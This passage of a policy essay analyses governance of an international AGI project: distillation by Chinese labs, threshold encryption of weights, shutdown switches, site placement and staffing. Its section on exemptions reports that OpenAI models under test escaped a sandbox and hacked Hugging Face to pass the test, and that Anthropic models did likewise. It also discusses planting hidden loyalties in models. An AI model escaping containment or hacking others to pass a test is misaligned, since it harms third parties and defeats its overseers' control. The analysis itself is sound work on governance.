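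The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, confirms that the practice is widespread. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. State projects could use the method too. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces and defence industry have published work on it, including on how to avoid detection.

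The computing saved can be large. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, training on 400 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a week on 1,000 chips. That is about a quarter of MAGIC's cap and a four-thousandth of Forethought's. The project would still need a model to start from, but it could download one that another company has published.

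Copying doesn't provide everything, however. Interconnects points out that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and that producing those attempts uses most of the computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the stronger argument that the biggest gains now come from this stage, so cutting Chinese companies off from American models would do little to reduce those gains. Copied examples help a model make its first progress on a new kind of task, after which it can improve by itself.

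DeepSeek's experience supports the view that chips still matter. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in comments that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. If copying had removed the need for a large cluster, he would have had little reason to complain. Transformer adds that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its strong Kimi K3 model came from copying. Epoch AI compared how three companies divided their computing between experiments and final training runs, and found inconclusive evidence on whether companies that follow the frontier use less computing for experiments.

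A secret project that combines these shortcuts is the worrying case for inspectors. If it starts from a stolen or published model and adds copied answers, it skips pre-training and does mostly reinforcement learning. It would need fewer chips, and inspectors would be less likely to recognise the work from power sensor readings.

The sole developer could prevent copying by barring outsiders from using its models, but this would break the promise of access that is meant to persuade states to join. As a compromise, it could offer an older model and keep the newest for internal use. This protection would end soon after the newer model came out, since Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

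### Checking that no one takes the project over

Members also have to watch the project itself. Forethought worries most that the United States, which would host half the project's computing power, might seize the data centers once they had produced AGI.

Its first safeguard is to encrypt the weights so that unlocking them takes at least six of the nine founding members, a two-thirds majority. One standard way is to divide the key among the founders. A computer draws a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five points are consistent with every possible key. The United States could not unlock the model alone, and any four founders could block the others from doing so. Six of the other eight could also unlock it without the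 United States, which may reduce US support for the arrangement.

Encryption protects a stored file, but chips need the decrypted weights to train the model or answer questions. A host that seized a site during a run could try to copy the weights from the chips' memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers letting only certain chips decrypt a model, but warns that those chips may not be secure enough. It also mentions the more speculative idea of splitting up the model. Each question passes through many layers in turn, so the operator could run one layer in a monitored data center and the rest elsewhere. A founding member that hosted all the other layers would have an incomplete model, but it could try to train a replacement for the missing layer, probably with far less computing than the whole model took.

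Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut the data centers down. If the switch sends a stop signal, the host can defeat it by first cutting the cable that carries the signal. Belfield describes a better arrangement, in which each chip slows down or stops unless a small processor on it keeps receiving renewed digital certificates. Cutting the cable would then slow or stop the host's own chips. The host could still try to disable the processors, which would be in its physical possession indefinitely.

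If any founder could stop the project alone, one might use its switch by mistake or to win an argument. If each of the nine founders had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.99^9, or about 9%. Requiring several founders to agree would make these shutdowns less likely, but would also delay the response to a real seizure.

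Spreading the data centers among members limits how many chips any host can seize. This protects the other members less than it seems to, because the United States already controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A government that had copied the model weights could run them on machines owned by American cloud companies without seizing the project's sites. Spreading out the chips therefore helps mainly if the weights are secure.

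Members would also have to check the project's staff and the AI itself. Forethought wants rules to prevent the system from being loyal to any single country or person. A few engineers with access to the training data might try to give it a hidden loyalty, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current tests cannot establish what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Members would need their own experts to read the code and data. These experts would give the project more honest observers, but also more people who could steal from it.

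Some of this checking inside the project replaces checks that a verifier would otherwise make on what licensed companies train in their large data centers. But a government can act against a company that breaks its licence, whereas if the host government takes over the project, the other members can appeal only to the host.

### One site or many

Belfield argues for concentrating the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies protecting them. He finds that a cluster spread over several countries would be less efficient, less secure and harder to monitor. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. Spreading the work would also make it harder to convince a rival that no secret training run was under way.

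He gives several reasons why a single joint project would reassure China. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, how much computing it would use and what data it would learn from, and they could pass some of this on to China. A surprise attack would be harder to plan, because the Americans would have to win over their allies in secret. And the more money the partners put into the joint project, the less likely it would be that one of them was hiding another of the same size. This last argument is weaker if model weights can leak, because a member with a copy could run a much smaller hidden project.

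Belfield's arrangement helps rivals more than allies. He expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide, and partners who disagree could object or leave. But with every cluster on American soil under American guard, those partners could do little to stop a takeover. Forethought's scattered sites protect partners better but give a suspicious outsider more places to inspect.

A compromise would be a few sites in different countries, with staff from other members present at each. Besides cameras, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a plant's design with the finished building, to check for hidden rooms where chips could run undeclared work. The founders could agree to this before construction began, which is easier than imposing it on a company's existing site.

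### Should anyone have an exemption?

Some supporters of a cap on training compute think it should apply to everyone, including an international body. They want a cap because no one knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if an international laboratory had built it. They also argue that if the threshold is low enough to exceed safely, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the sole developer should not exceed it either. They add that people may accept a rule that nobody exceeds the cap, but will not accept one that lets a supposedly more responsible group do so.

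Events in 2026 made the worry about control more concrete. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could combine software flaws into a cyberattack. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, but they found a flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts millions of AI models. They did so because they had inferred that its library might help them pass the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

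International ownership would not have fixed the flaw in the sandbox. The sole developer would probably hire many of the same engineers and use similar methods, and its models would be more capable than those that escaped. A verifier could have such accidents too, since under a licensing system it would have to test other developers' models for the same dangerous abilities.

Supporters of a monopoly reply that safety depends partly on how fast a developer moves. A developer without rivals could spend a few months building a test site with no internet connection, or decide that a test was not worth the risk. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor whom Conger quotes, questioned whether OpenAI's test was worth the risk. OpenAI accepted stricter controls that slowed its research, but only after the attack. A sole developer would have less reason to wait for an accident before adopting such controls.

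The disagreement is mainly about whether more time would solve the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. If it is merely difficult, a developer that can go slowly has a much better chance of succeeding than several companies in a race. If it is impossible, the sole developer is safe only if it stops, which a flat ban requires from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to keep measuring how hard the problem is and remain willing to give up its goal.

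Whether a body founded to build AGI would give it up depends on who decides. In Forethought's draft treaty, the general policy on scaling up needs two-thirds of the votes, but starting or pausing a training run is not a major decision. Within that policy, the United States could set the pace with its 52% of the votes, and the other founders' strongest means of slowing development would be the emergency switch.

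### Do builders know better what to look for?

Governments have set up institutes that examine frontier AI models without building them, and Belfield lists ten countries and the European Union in a network of these institutes. They offer a partial test of the 1946 claim that an agency that only polices would miss new dangers and fail to keep good scientists.

The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, dates from 2023. It tests leading companies' models, in some cases before release, and has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the prediction about scientists has not come true so far. The institute also does its own research, which makes it more attractive to scientists than a pure police force would be.

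But its expertise comes partly from the companies, which trained its recruits and decide how much access to give. If a sole developer replaced those companies, a separate verifier would have to recruit people whose experience was more out of date each year. The 1946 claim is therefore fairly weak today but would become stronger after a monopoly had lasted some time.

Experience building AI would help a great deal in deciding how large a hidden cluster could be without posing a danger. When a better method cuts the computing needed for a dangerous ability, a developer at the frontier is likely to know first and can warn inspectors to look for smaller clusters. That experience would hardly help anyone find a hidden data center, which takes satellite analysts, customs officers and informants.

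Running a popular model can also help a developer detect a secret project. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. A sole developer that noticed someone collecting millions of programming answers would have a lead that satellites could not provide. The American agencies recommend that companies compare their records because copiers divide their requests among several providers, but with a single provider, most of the evidence would already be in one place.

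This advantage has limits. Anthropic found that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, so an investigator might trace the copying only as far as a middleman. A verifier could also require licensed companies to hand over the same records. The developer could share what it learns by lending engineers to a separate inspectorate, which would also have less reason to hide the developer's leaks.

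### Hiring the people a secret project needs

A rich sole developer might weaken secret projects by hiring the researchers they depend on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and the paper speculates that pay is part of the reason. It also notes that many of the most important inventions came from the companies with the most computing power. A project with the best salaries and most of the chips would be very attractive to researchers.

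The international developer would have the most trouble drawing researchers away from China, the rival that matters most. Security rules like those Belfield describes would probably exclude many Chinese citizens, and a government running a secret project could stop its researchers from leaving. The developer would recruit more easily from companies and smaller states, whose researchers are freer to move.

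Founding the project could also make the problem worse for a while, because its members would close the other frontier laboratories. If 20,000 people had the relevant skills, which is within MIRI's range, and the project hired 5,000, the other 15,000 would have no lawful frontier work, and some might consider offers from elsewhere. A flat ban would put all 20,000 in that position. When governments faced a similar risk after the Soviet Union collapsed, they paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A verifier could copy that programme, but only a sole developer could offer the most ambitious researchers the work they want to do.
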